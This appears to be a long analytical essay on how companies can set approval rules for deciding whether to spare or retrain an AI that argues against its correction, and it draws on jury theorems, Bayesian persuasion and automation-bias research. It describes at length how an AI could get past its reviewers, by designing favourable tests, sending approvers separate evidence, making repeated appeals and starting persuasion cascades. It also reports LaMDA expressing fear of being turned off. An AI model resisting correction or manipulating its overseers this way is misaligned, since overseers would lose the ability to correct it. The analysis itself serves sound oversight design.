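A company could test its own approvers, but confirming a low failure rate takes more cases than it is likely to have. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software must almost never fail. Testing approvers requires less extreme numbers, but they are still large. To show with 95% confidence that three approvers jointly pass fewer than one bad case in 1,000, the company would have to give them about 3,000 bad cases and see the panel refuse every one. Checking a claim of 1% would take a few hundred. A test of 100 bad cases could still reveal a serious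 problem, since a panel that passes 4% of bad cases would probably pass at least one of them.

### Choosing approvers who work differently

The Eckhardt and Lee formula assumes all the approvers come from one pool. A company can instead choose people who check in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods to write their programs. They found that this reduces joint failures and that, in theory, the programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

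Two approvers with different weaknesses can give more protection than two whose errors are independent, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all bad cases rest on false records and half on faulty reasoning. An engineer who knows the test logs falls for 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second. An outside logician falls for 18% of the first and 2% of the second. Each falls for 10% of bad cases overall. For either kind, the chance that a bad case persuades both is 2% of 18%, or 0.36%, well below the 1% that independence would give. Two engineers with the same strengths would both approve 1.6% of bad cases.

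The mixed pair also leaves the AI less to gain from choosing its argument. Against two engineers, it could use faulty reasoning every time and succeed 3.2% of the time. Both kinds of argument are equally unlikely to succeed against the engineer and the logician. This benefit depends on the approvers having different weaknesses, which different job titles may not ensure. An argument that is strong against both approvers would still get through.

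For two-out-of-three rules, Littlewood and Miller found no simple way to choose the best mix of methods without assuming conditions that nobody could verify in practice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Similarly, training approvers on the same past mistakes could improve each one but make the group less varied.

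### The price in wrongful corrections

Each extra required approval also makes it harder to spare an AI that deserves to be spared. If each approver recognises a sound case 80% of the time, independently of the others, three approvers who must all agree will spare a deserving AI only 51% of the time. Requiring just two of the three to agree raises this to 90%.

| Rule | Bad cases approved, independent errors | Bad cases approved, 5% of them strong | Bad cases approved, AI always picks a strong one | Sound cases approved |
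|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Both of two | 1% | 4.4% | 81% | 64% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 97% | 90% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 3.7% | 73% | 51% |
| All of five | 0.001% | 3.0% | 59% | 33% |

If approvers' errors are independent, requiring two of three to approve leads to fewer wrongful sparings and fewer wrongful corrections than relying on a single approver. Requiring all three to approve cuts wrongful sparings further, from 2.8% to 0.1%, but causes many more wrongful corrections. If some bad cases are strong, requiring all three cuts wrongful sparings only from 5.8% to 3.7%, with the same increase in wrongful corrections.

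Whether an extra approver is worth the drawbacks depends on the stakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of screening projects that may be good or bad. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two reviewers in a row accept it. In a "polyarchy", one acceptance is enough, so the other reviewer can still accept a project that the first rejects. If the reviewers are equally skilled in both systems, the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

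Sah and Stiglitz offer a way to choose between requiring both signatures and requiring only one. The two systems treat a project differently only if the reviewers disagree about it, so the choice depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. Two approvers with the skills above disagree on 32% of sound cases and 18% of bad ones. If sound and bad cases are equally common, requiring both signatures is better when a wrongful sparing is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful correction.

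The same method works for three approvers. The two-of-three rule and unanimity differ only when exactly two approve, which happens with 38.4% of sound cases and, if errors are independent, 2.7% of bad ones. With equal numbers of sound and bad cases, unanimity is better if a wrongful sparing is more than about 14 times as harmful as a wrongful correction. Two of three is better if it is between 0.4 and 14 times as harmful, and below 0.4 a single approval should be enough. Above 512 times, even three approvals are not enough evidence, and the company should never spare a model.

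These boundaries depend on what share of the cases are bad. If nine in ten of the cases that reach the approvers are bad, unanimity is already better once a wrongful sparing is 1.6 times as harmful as a wrongful correction. A company therefore has much more reason to require every signature if its failed tests nearly always reveal real faults than if its tests often misfire.

This ordering changes when some bad cases are strong. Suppose that 5% of bad cases are strong, as in the earlier example, and that sound and bad cases are again equally common. Two of three is then the best rule up to a cost ratio of about 15.5, and above that the company does best never to spare a model. Unanimity is never the best rule here, because a false argument that persuades two approvers will usually persuade the third, while a sound case often loses one approver by chance. Three approvals are therefore slightly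 weaker evidence of a sound case than two approvals and a refusal.

That result depends on all sound cases being equally easy to recognise. If half of them persuade each approver 98% of the time and the other half 62% of the time, the average is still 80%, but all three approvers now accept 59% of sound cases. Unanimity is then the best rule again for cost ratios between about 12 and 16, which is still a narrow range compared with 14 to 512 under independence.

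If the AI can always pick a strong case, the approvers' signatures can mislead the company. Three approvers would spare 73% of undeserving models and 51% of deserving ones, so their agreement to spare a model would be a reason to think it needs correction.

So far, each approver's skill has stayed the same under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers set their own standards, and they found that reviewers in a hierarchy are more lenient because each knows that the other will check the project too. This leniency can be reasonable, since very strict standards would reject too many good projects when two people must both say yes. But it can also cancel the protection that extra approvers add. If three approvers relax until a bad case persuades each of them 46% of the time, together they let through about 10% of bad cases (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46), the same as one strict approver.

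In one of their worked examples, where good and bad projects have equal stakes, this adjustment reverses the usual advice. A pool with more bad projects favours the hierarchy when standards are fixed, but if reviewers can adjust their standards, the polyarchy does better when most projects are bad, because each reviewer becomes strict and rejected projects still get a second look. The example uses a very simple model of errors, so it is a poor guide to any actual company, but it does show that a rule's effect depends partly on how people respond to it.

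Reviewing also takes time. In a later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weighed the gains from more review against its cost and worked out the best committee size and the best level of agreement to require. For the coding model, a third approver who reduces wrongful sparings by less than a percentage point might be more useful rerunning the test.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

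The most famous argument for asking several people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. His jury theorem applies to majority votes on questions with a right answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large group is almost certain to be. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time in a group of three, 94% in a group of five and 98% in a group of nine.

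Both conditions of Condorcet's theorem matter. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group does worse than a smaller one, which is why two of three approvers did worse than one against a strong case. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the other condition, independence, "notoriously violated". They instead prove a more modest result, that large groups are fallible but better than small ones.

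In the invented example, the share of bad cases that a majority approves falls from 10% with one approver to 5.8% with three and 5.1% with five. It can never go below 5%, however many people the company asks, because most people find the strong cases convincing.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence, are in tension. Across all bad cases, each approver in the example is right 90% of the time, which meets the competence condition, but the approvers' errors are correlated. In the strong cases alone, their errors are independent, but each approver is right only 10% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions, but they defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable. The dispute is not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's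 *Jury Theorems* explains that some theorists derive rival results in which the best group is finite and possibly small.

### How unanimity can change the votes

All these calculations assume that approvers vote for what they personally believe after checking the case. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that in criminal trials where conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror who wants the right verdict may have reason to vote against their own belief. Sparing an AI corresponds to conviction here, because it is the outcome that needs everyone's agreement.

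Suppose the security specialist has read the coding model's defence and doubts it. If approval must be unanimous, her vote changes the outcome only if the engineer and the manager both approve, because otherwise the retraining goes ahead anyway. So she should decide as if both had approved. With the skills assumed earlier and independent errors, two approvals are 64 times as likely for a sound case as for a bad one. Her doubt is 4.5 times as likely for a bad case as for a sound one. If she began with even odds, the case would be about 14 times as likely to be sound as bad. She should therefore approve despite her doubt, unless wrongly sparing the model would be more than 14 times as bad as wrongly correcting it.

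But the engineer and the manager can reason in the same way, and then their approvals no longer show that they found the case convincing. If the two mistakes are equally bad, then under Feddersen and Pesendorfer's approach each approver who doubts a case signs it anyway about 34% of the time, and none would do better by changing her behaviour alone. Requiring all three to approve then spares 6.9% of the undeserving models, instead of 0.1%, and 66% of the deserving ones. The two-of-three rule, which gives approvers no reason to vote against their own judgement, does better on both counts, sparing 2.8% of the undeserving models and 90% of the deserving ones.

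Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that when a jury must be unanimous, the chance of a mistake does not shrink towards zero as the jury grows, as it does when any other fixed share of votes is required.

The cost ratio of 14 was also the point above which unanimity was the better rule, and the two thresholds match for a reason. Below 14, unanimity is stricter than the stakes justify, so approvers who understand this have a reason to undo some of the strictness by signing despite their doubts. That reason disappears above 14, and unanimity works as intended. The backfire is therefore mainly a risk for companies that require unanimity when the two mistakes are about equally serious.

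*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory in a laboratory with groups of three and six. Each person received some private information about the right answer, and the group voted by majority or by unanimity. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups of six wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts. One likely reason is that under unanimity a single person who sticks to her own information can block a conviction, and a group of six often has such a person.

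The theory also leaves out approvers' ability to show each other evidence before they vote. Its jurors have hunches that they cannot share, but the specialist may be able to prove to her colleagues that the folder labels were correct. Proof that a claim is false outweighs any number of approvals. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends the unanimity rule by extending the jury models to include communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. The risk of backfire is therefore probably greatest for claims that approvers can only judge by feel, such as the coding model's warning that retraining would damage its skills.

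### What repeated appeals do

A threshold limits the chance that one attempt succeeds, but an AI, or an employee who agrees with it, may try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

Ten tries against two approvers thus give an AI almost the same chance of a wrong approval as one try against a single approver. After 69 tries, the chance is even. Three approvers with a joint error rate of 0.1% give more protection, since ten tries raise the chance only to 1%, but an AI that can write a new memo in seconds could make a great many tries.

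The AI's chance of winning a reprieve depends as much on what changes between attempts as on how many there are. If the same two people reread the same memo, they will probably give the same answer. In the example with 5% strong cases, sending one memo for a bad case to ten new pairs of approvers wins a reprieve about 8% of the time, because a weak memo is still weak when a new pair reads it. Sending ten different arguments, each with the same 5% chance of being strong, succeeds about 36% of the time. Raising the panel from two approvers to five reduces this only to 26%. These figures assume that the AI learns nothing from a refusal. If the approvers explain their reasons, the next memo could be more persuasive.

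An appeal can also spare a deserving AI that the first panel refused, much as a polyarchy can accept a good project that one reviewer rejected. Three approvers who must all agree spare a deserving model 51% of the time. If a refused case can go to a second panel of three, the chance rises to 76%, and with a third panel to 88%, nearly as high as under a two-of-three rule. If errors are independent, the three panels would spare only 0.3% of undeserving models, compared with 2.8% under the two-of-three rule. But if 5% of bad cases are strong, the three panels would spare 5.0% and the two-of-three rule 5.8%, a small improvement for a process that can require nine people.

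A later panel should also know about earlier refusals. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a firm in a polyarchy sees a worse mix of projects because some are the other firm's rejects. If the firms label the projects they reject, the next reviewer can hold those to a higher standard. Without such a label, a second panel would judge the coding model's memo as if nobody had refused it.

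## Can one argument win over every approver?

One argument can persuade every approver, most easily when they all see the same evidence and need equally little of it to be convinced. The calculations so far treated the strength of each case as fixed, but an AI that helps run its own tests may also influence what evidence exists. Economists have worked out how much a persuader in that position can achieve, even against listeners who always reason well. Experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people on political opinions and charitable giving, but not on whether to correct an AI.

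### Persuading approvers who reason correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. He chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to run, and must report whatever it finds. Even though the judge knows he chose it to get a conviction, the prosecutor can win more often than he would with an investigation that settled whether the defendant was guilty.

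The same arithmetic applies to the coding model. Suppose an approver starts out 30% confident that sparing it is right and needs to be at least 50% confident to agree, which is a sensible standard if wrongful sparing and wrongful correction are equally bad. With no evidence, she refuses. If the evidence always revealed the truth, she would agree 30% of the time. The model proposes a rerun of the folder test that every sound model passes and that faulty models pass three times in seven. Out of 1,000 such cases, all 300 sound models pass, and so do 300 of the 700 faulty ones. A pass therefore leaves her exactly 50% confident, which is enough for her to agree. Since 600 of the 1,000 models pass, she agrees 60% of the time.

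No test could persuade her more often. Her confidence across the possible results must average the 30% she started with, so it can rise after some results only if it falls after others. If *p* is her starting confidence and *t* the confidence she needs, the persuader's best chance of success is *p*/*t*, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

Adding identical approvers changes nothing if everyone sees the same evidence, because they all reach 50% confidence together and all sign. If all must agree, an approver who needs 90% confidence, because she thinks a wrongful sparing is nine times as bad as a wrongful correction, lowers the model's best chance from 60% to 33% (0.3/0.9). To satisfy her, the model has to propose a much harder test, which all 300 sound models pass but only 33 of the 700 faulty ones do. If any two of three approvers are enough, though, the model only has to persuade the other two, and its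 best chance is 60% again.

Requiring more approvals therefore blocks fewer sound cases here than in the earlier calculations, where each extra approval blocked many. In those calculations, approvers made random mistakes about evidence of a fixed quality, but here the persuader has to supply better evidence to satisfy a stricter panel.

These limits depend on strong assumptions. The persuader and the approvers must begin with the same beliefs, the approvers must know exactly how hard the test is, and the persuader must be unable to distort or hide a result. If an approver wrongly believes that every faulty model fails the rerun, a test that all models pass will persuade her every time. Letting the persuader hide results need not change the outcome. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the persuader publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings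 to reveal. Approvers who know what the persuader could have learned can treat silence as bad news.

An approver can also run her own check, but it may help less than she expects. Suppose she inspects the folder labels, which exposes one faulty model in five and never casts doubt on a sound one. If the model doesn't foresee the check, she catches 60 of the 300 faulty models that passed the rerun. If the model does foresee it, the model can propose an easier rerun that 375 faulty models pass. Her inspection then catches 75 of them, and 300 still get through. A check that the model foresees reduces the number that get through only if it catches more than four faulty models in seven.

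### Winning over different approvers in different ways

Approvers rarely have exactly the same concerns, and a persuader can exploit the differences. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to a politician who needs a set number of votes and designs a public test of a policy. If the politician doesn't need every vote, the politician's best test can produce different results that win over different coalitions.

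In an invented example, an AI gets two of three approvers to sign for each of 1,000 models, although 700 are faulty. Of the models, 300 are sound, 350 have a security fault and 350 have a reliability fault. All three approvers agree that only sound models deserve sparing, and each values sparing a sound model at 1. The security specialist counts sparing a model with a security fault as a loss of 2.6 and one with a reliability fault as a loss of only 0.4. The engineer's figures are the other way round, and the manager counts either fault as a loss of 0.4. The AI proposes a test that rules out one fault for each model. The test reports "no security fault" for half the sound models and all those with a reliability fault. The specialist weighs 150 sound models against 350 with a fault she thinks minor (150 − 0.4 × 350 = +10), so she signs, as does the manager. The test reports "no reliability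 fault" for the rest, and the engineer and the manager sign by the same calculation.

Under a two-of-three rule, the company then spares all 1,000 models, 700 of them faulty. If all three must agree, the AI has to satisfy the specialist and the engineer at once, and it can get at most 500 models spared, 200 of them faulty. Each of the three does better under unanimity by her own standards. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that if a majority would refuse without any evidence, a majority is at least as well off under unanimity as under simple majority rule. They also warn that a higher threshold can lead to too many refusals, particularly when voters would disagree even if they knew all the facts.

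Private evidence can give the persuader even more room. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) studies a persuader who can show each voter something different. If everyone must agree and all are judging the same question, private evidence gains him nothing, and he does exactly as well as if he faced the most demanding voter alone. If fewer votes are enough, he can gain a great deal from it.

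Suppose three approvers each need to be 50% confident that a model is sound, and any two of them can spare it. The AI sends each approver a separate test result. A sound model passes all three tests, while a faulty one passes exactly two in 64% of cases, with each pair equally likely. Each approver still sees a pass from three in seven faulty models, so a pass still leaves her 50% confident. But the company now spares 750 of every 1,000 models, of which 300 are sound and 450 are faulty.

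| Approvers and evidence | Models spared per 1,000 | Faulty models among them |
|---|---|---|
| Any number who need 50%, same evidence | 600 | 300 |
| One of them needs 90%, all must agree | 333 | 33 |
| Two need 50% and one needs 90%, any two enough, same evidence | 600 | 300 |
| Three who need 50%, any two enough, separate private evidence | 750 | 450 |

The approvers could defeat this trick by comparing their results, since only a faulty model ever gets mixed ones.

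Bardhi and Guo's result is more extreme. With any threshold short of unanimity, their persuader can make approval practically certain. The AI would send nearly everyone a favourable result nearly every time, whether or not the model was sound. An approver's signature would then matter only in the rare cases where exactly one colleague also signed, and the AI would ensure that the model was sound in almost all of those cases. An approver who reasoned like the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory would therefore sign. An approver who asked only whether the result had convinced her would refuse, because she would know that a favourable result was almost guaranteed. The 450 faulty models in the table are probably a better guide to the danger than certain approval, and even that figure assumes an AI that can control three separate streams of evidence.

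### When one approver brings the others along

All these models assume that approvers absorb evidence without effort, but a real approver may face a test log of several thousand lines. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) assume that reading takes effort. Their persuader needs a committee's agreement and chooses which members get the full report. His best strategy can be what they call a persuasion cascade, in which he convinces one member and relies on her support to sway another.

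Suppose an approver gains 1 from rightly sparing a model, loses 1 from wrongly sparing it, and loses 0.4 in time and effort from studying the log. The security specialist thinks there is a 30% chance that sparing the model is right from a security point of view. Studying the log would leave her worse off on average (0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1), and so would signing without reading it (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4). If she is the only approver, she always refuses.

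Now the company adds the engineer and requires both signatures. The engineer puts the chance at 45% for her own concerns, which makes the log just worth reading, and she signs if she is satisfied with it. Her concerns overlap with the specialist's, so her approval raises his confidence to 65%. The specialist then does better by signing without reading the log (0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30) than by reading it first (0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25). Requiring the second signature has raised the chance of sparing the model from zero to 45%.

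This contradicts a result of Bardhi and Guo, in whose model an extra voter never helps the persuader. They attribute the difference to the effort of reading. In their model, evidence takes no effort to absorb and the persuader decides how precise it is, so another voter can only make approval harder to win. Their assumption about effort seems close enough for a short list of folder labels, but Caillaud and Tirole's assumption that reading takes effort is more realistic for the claim that retraining would damage valuable skills, which might take weeks to test.

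The specialist is being reasonable, since the engineer's approval is good evidence if she studied the log. The cascade becomes dangerous when the engineer has misread the log or only skimmed it, because nobody after her will read it. Caillaud and Tirole also found that, under unanimity, a persuader does better when the members' interests are more alike, because each approval is then stronger evidence for the next member.

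### How persuasive AI systems are

Real approvers are not perfect reasoners, and an AI can talk to them as well as choose evidence. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) publicly committed to their methods beforehand, then ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. Participants didn't know which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat about a neutral topic. Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, shifted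 them by 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, were paid to do research and could win £1,000, shifted them by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. A limit on length would therefore still leave an AI as persuasive as an expert human.

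The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. An approver can check claims afterwards, but a false claim is harder to find among many. If one claim in 37 is false and she has time to check five at random, she has a 14% chance of finding it. With 12 claims, her chance would be 42%. If three approvers each checked five of the 37 without coordinating, there would be a 35% chance that at least one of them found it.

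The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised average giving by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A decline over months is too slow to protect a decision made the same week, and the researchers did not measure how much of the effect fades within days.

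These results don't show how often an AI would talk an approver into sparing it. The participants were members of the public giving opinions about policy, each alone, with no duty to check anything and no record to check against. An approver would know that the model has a stake in her answer. She would also have to sign something, and a change of opinion is a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. An argument might therefore get an approver's signature while barely changing her stated confidence, or impress her without getting her to sign.

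Expertise may help approvers resist an AI's argument, though the evidence is weak. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But these figures only compare the AI with human persuaders, and experts might be easy or hard for both to persuade.

### Do different people resist the same argument differently?

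A company could protect itself by mixing engineers, lawyers and security specialists if they responded to arguments in quite different ways, but research on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that when people from different groups receive new information about a policy, they move in the same direction by similar amounts. Democrats and Republicans may start far apart, but an argument for a policy makes both somewhat more favourable to it, and the gap between them stays about the same. The evidence comes from many survey experiments that randomly assigned who received the information.

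An argument that raises every approver's confidence by the same amount won't necessarily win them all over. Suppose three approvers start out 20%, 35% and 45% confident that sparing the model is right, and each needs to reach 50% to approve. An argument that adds 13 points wins over only the third. It takes 15 points to win over two of them and 30 to win over all three. The company's protection here depends on how sceptical each approver is at the outset and how much proof she wants. A panel drawn from three departments would look diverse, but if all its members started at 45%, an argument that added five points would win over every one of them.

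Coppock's finding is also about averages. An experiment can't show how the same person would have responded both with and without the information, so two groups with the same average shift may each contain people who moved a lot and people who didn't move at all. Participants in a survey experiment also generally don't check the information they are given, whereas the earlier pairing of an engineer with a logician relied on each being able to check something that the other couldn't. *Persuasion in Parallel* counts against expecting much from a difference in background alone, but not against that kind of diversity.

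An AI might get around a mixed panel by tailoring its argument to each member, but two large experiments from 2025 found different effects from tailoring. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as a human. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, found that personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack its replies with information, had much larger effects.

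The larger study is probably the better guide to how much a demographic profile helps a model persuade someone. But a model can learn more about an approver than her age and education. The coding model may have worked with the engineer for months and could know which kinds of evidence she never questions. Neither experiment tested that kind of knowledge.

### The same argument, the same evidence, the same employer

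Approvers may fail together because they all find the same argument convincing, rely on the same false record, or want the same outcome, and each cause has a different remedy.

Another approver can help catch the flaw in a convincing but mistaken argument if she knows something the others don't. For example, three engineers might accept the claim that an ambiguous permission notice misled the coding model, but the person who wrote the notice might reject that claim.

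False evidence is harder to guard against, because careful reasoning about a false log leads to the wrong answer. Suppose that in 2% of bad cases the log is wrong in a way no reader could detect, and that in the rest each approver independently has a one in ten chance of wrongly approving. Three approvers who must all agree would let through about 2.1% of bad cases instead of 0.1%. Adding a fourth who reads the same log lowers this only to 2.0%. If the fourth instead examines the machine that recorded the trials and discovers half the false logs, the figure falls to about 1%.

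Requiring several signatures can fail completely when every signer relies on the same evidence. In February 2025, several authorised signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction that a compromised display showed as a routine transfer, and thieves took about $1.5 billion. This didn't require the signers to be careless or dishonest, and another signer using the same display would probably have approved it too.

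Shared incentives can lower the amount of proof people ask for. Suppose everyone on a panel ought to need 90% confidence, but a bonus tied to the release date leads them all to settle for 50%. By the arithmetic of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the number of faulty AI models that a clever persuader can get past them rises from 33 in 1,000 to 300 in 1,000, even if no one on the panel believes anything false about the test. Requiring the agreement of one outsider who gets no bonus and still insists on 90% would bring the number back down to 33. Under a two-of-three rule, she would make no difference because the other two could approve without her.

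An approver from outside the company may still depend on it for her evidence, as OpenAI's embedded assessors do. Independent access to the machine also doesn't remove the pressure of a release date. If a company fixes only one of these weaknesses, its panel could look independent while its members still fail together.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In a well-known case, an AI persuaded one employee, but its argument spread no further. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, for offensive language. After long conversations with it, he came to believe it was sentient. In the transcript he published, LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. He also wrote that it wanted engineers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it.

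Lemoine and a collaborator took the evidence to Google's management. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, who led responsible innovation there, looked into the claims and dismissed them. Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him that the evidence did not support them. The company put him on leave in June 2022, after he took the matter outside Google, and fired him the following month.

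Nobody was proposing to shut LaMDA down or retrain it because of its behaviour, but if Google had been planning such a correction and Lemoine alone could have cancelled it, he might well have done so. His colleagues had the same transcript and came to a different conclusion, which is what supporters of multi-party approval hope for.

The case is weaker support than it first appears. Lemoine said he had reached his view as a priest, not as a scientist, so his colleagues may have been judging it by a standard he had never applied. His claim was also extraordinary. An argument that two folders have the wrong labels is much easier to believe and might spread more readily through a company. Google had commercial reasons to reject the idea that its product was a person, whereas a company with a release date to meet has reasons to accept that its model needs no retraining. And LaMDA was far less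 capable than the systems that out-argued champion debaters four years later.

The managers' distance from the conversations may have mattered most. Lemoine had talked with LaMDA at length, while they had his written evidence to assess. They might still have disagreed with him if each had spent as many hours with it, but we can't infer that from their refusal.

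## Do groups catch an AI's wrong advice more often than individuals do?

In the two experiments that test this most directly, groups did not catch a machine's wrong advice more often than individuals did. In a flight simulation, pairs followed about as many wrong instructions from a computer as people working alone did. In a later online study, groups of two or three followed an algorithm's wrong predictions more often than individuals did. Neither machine argued for its advice or had anything to gain from it, so the results apply only partly to approvers reading an AI's defence of itself.

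### A second crew member in the cockpit

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contradictory information. An engineer who accepts the coding model's false claim that the labels are wrong without looking at them makes a commission error. She makes an omission error if she doesn't notice that the model's memo leaves out the trials in which the labels were right.

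*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on experiments from the 1990s, first examined how an automated aid affects people working alone. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that signaled when to press a button. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

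These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. The aid made them more accurate overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An adviser can therefore improve people's accuracy overall and still lead them into mistakes that they would rarely make without it.

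The second experiment added two-person crews, with 48 students working alone and 96 in crews. In each crew, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of those events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and neither number differed significantly from that of students working alone.

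Following 3.25 of six wrong instructions is a failure rate of 54%. If both members of a pair had checked independently and either could have stopped a mistake, pairs would have followed about 29% of the wrong instructions, or 1.8 of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small benefit but would almost certainly have detected one that large.

However, the co-pilot was an extra observer with less power than an approver would have, because the student flying could press the button without the co-pilot's agreement. The multiplication problems may also have mattered. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A manager who reads the coding model's memo between two meetings is distracted in much the same way as the co-pilot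 was.

Skitka's group also tried three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they must. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for students told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. Ordering students to check made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. None of the training reduced omission errors.

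The 2010 review is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible, since students who had learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. In the coding model's case, an instruction on the approval form telling everyone to check the evidence might achieve very little. Showing approvers how earlier reviewers went wrong could help more, though it might not help them notice what a memo leaves out.

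A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center tested pilots in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the study could not show whether the second pilot helped. It does suggest that the students' errors were not due only to inexperience, which agrees with the review's finding that the bias affects experts as well as novices.

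### Groups with an algorithm's advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups. Online participants read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Each profile came with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that courts in several US states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone, and another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case by text and had to agree on an answer before moving on. Everyone had already seen the algorithm get three of eight practice cases wrong. Each correct answer in the main task earned a 40-cent bonus.

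| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and both differences were statistically significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups and individuals. The algorithm was right in about 57% of the cases, so the groups' extra mistakes from following bad advice nearly cancelled out their gains from following good advice.

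Groups could do worse than individuals if the adviser were less reliable than the one in this study. If people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as they did here, groups would do better only when the advice was right more than about 54% of the time. Suppose that 30% of the models that fail a test deserve sparing, as in the earlier example about the prosecutor's arithmetic, and that every one of them asks to be spared. The advice would then be right 30% of the time, and groups would make the correct decision 45% of the time, compared with 52% for individuals. Real approvers would probably become more suspicious of the adviser if they learned how often it was wrong.

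Groups may have relied on the algorithm more because of how they used it in discussion. In the chat logs, some groups opened with its prediction, and some members cited it to support what they already thought. It also served as a tie-breaker. In one group, a participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

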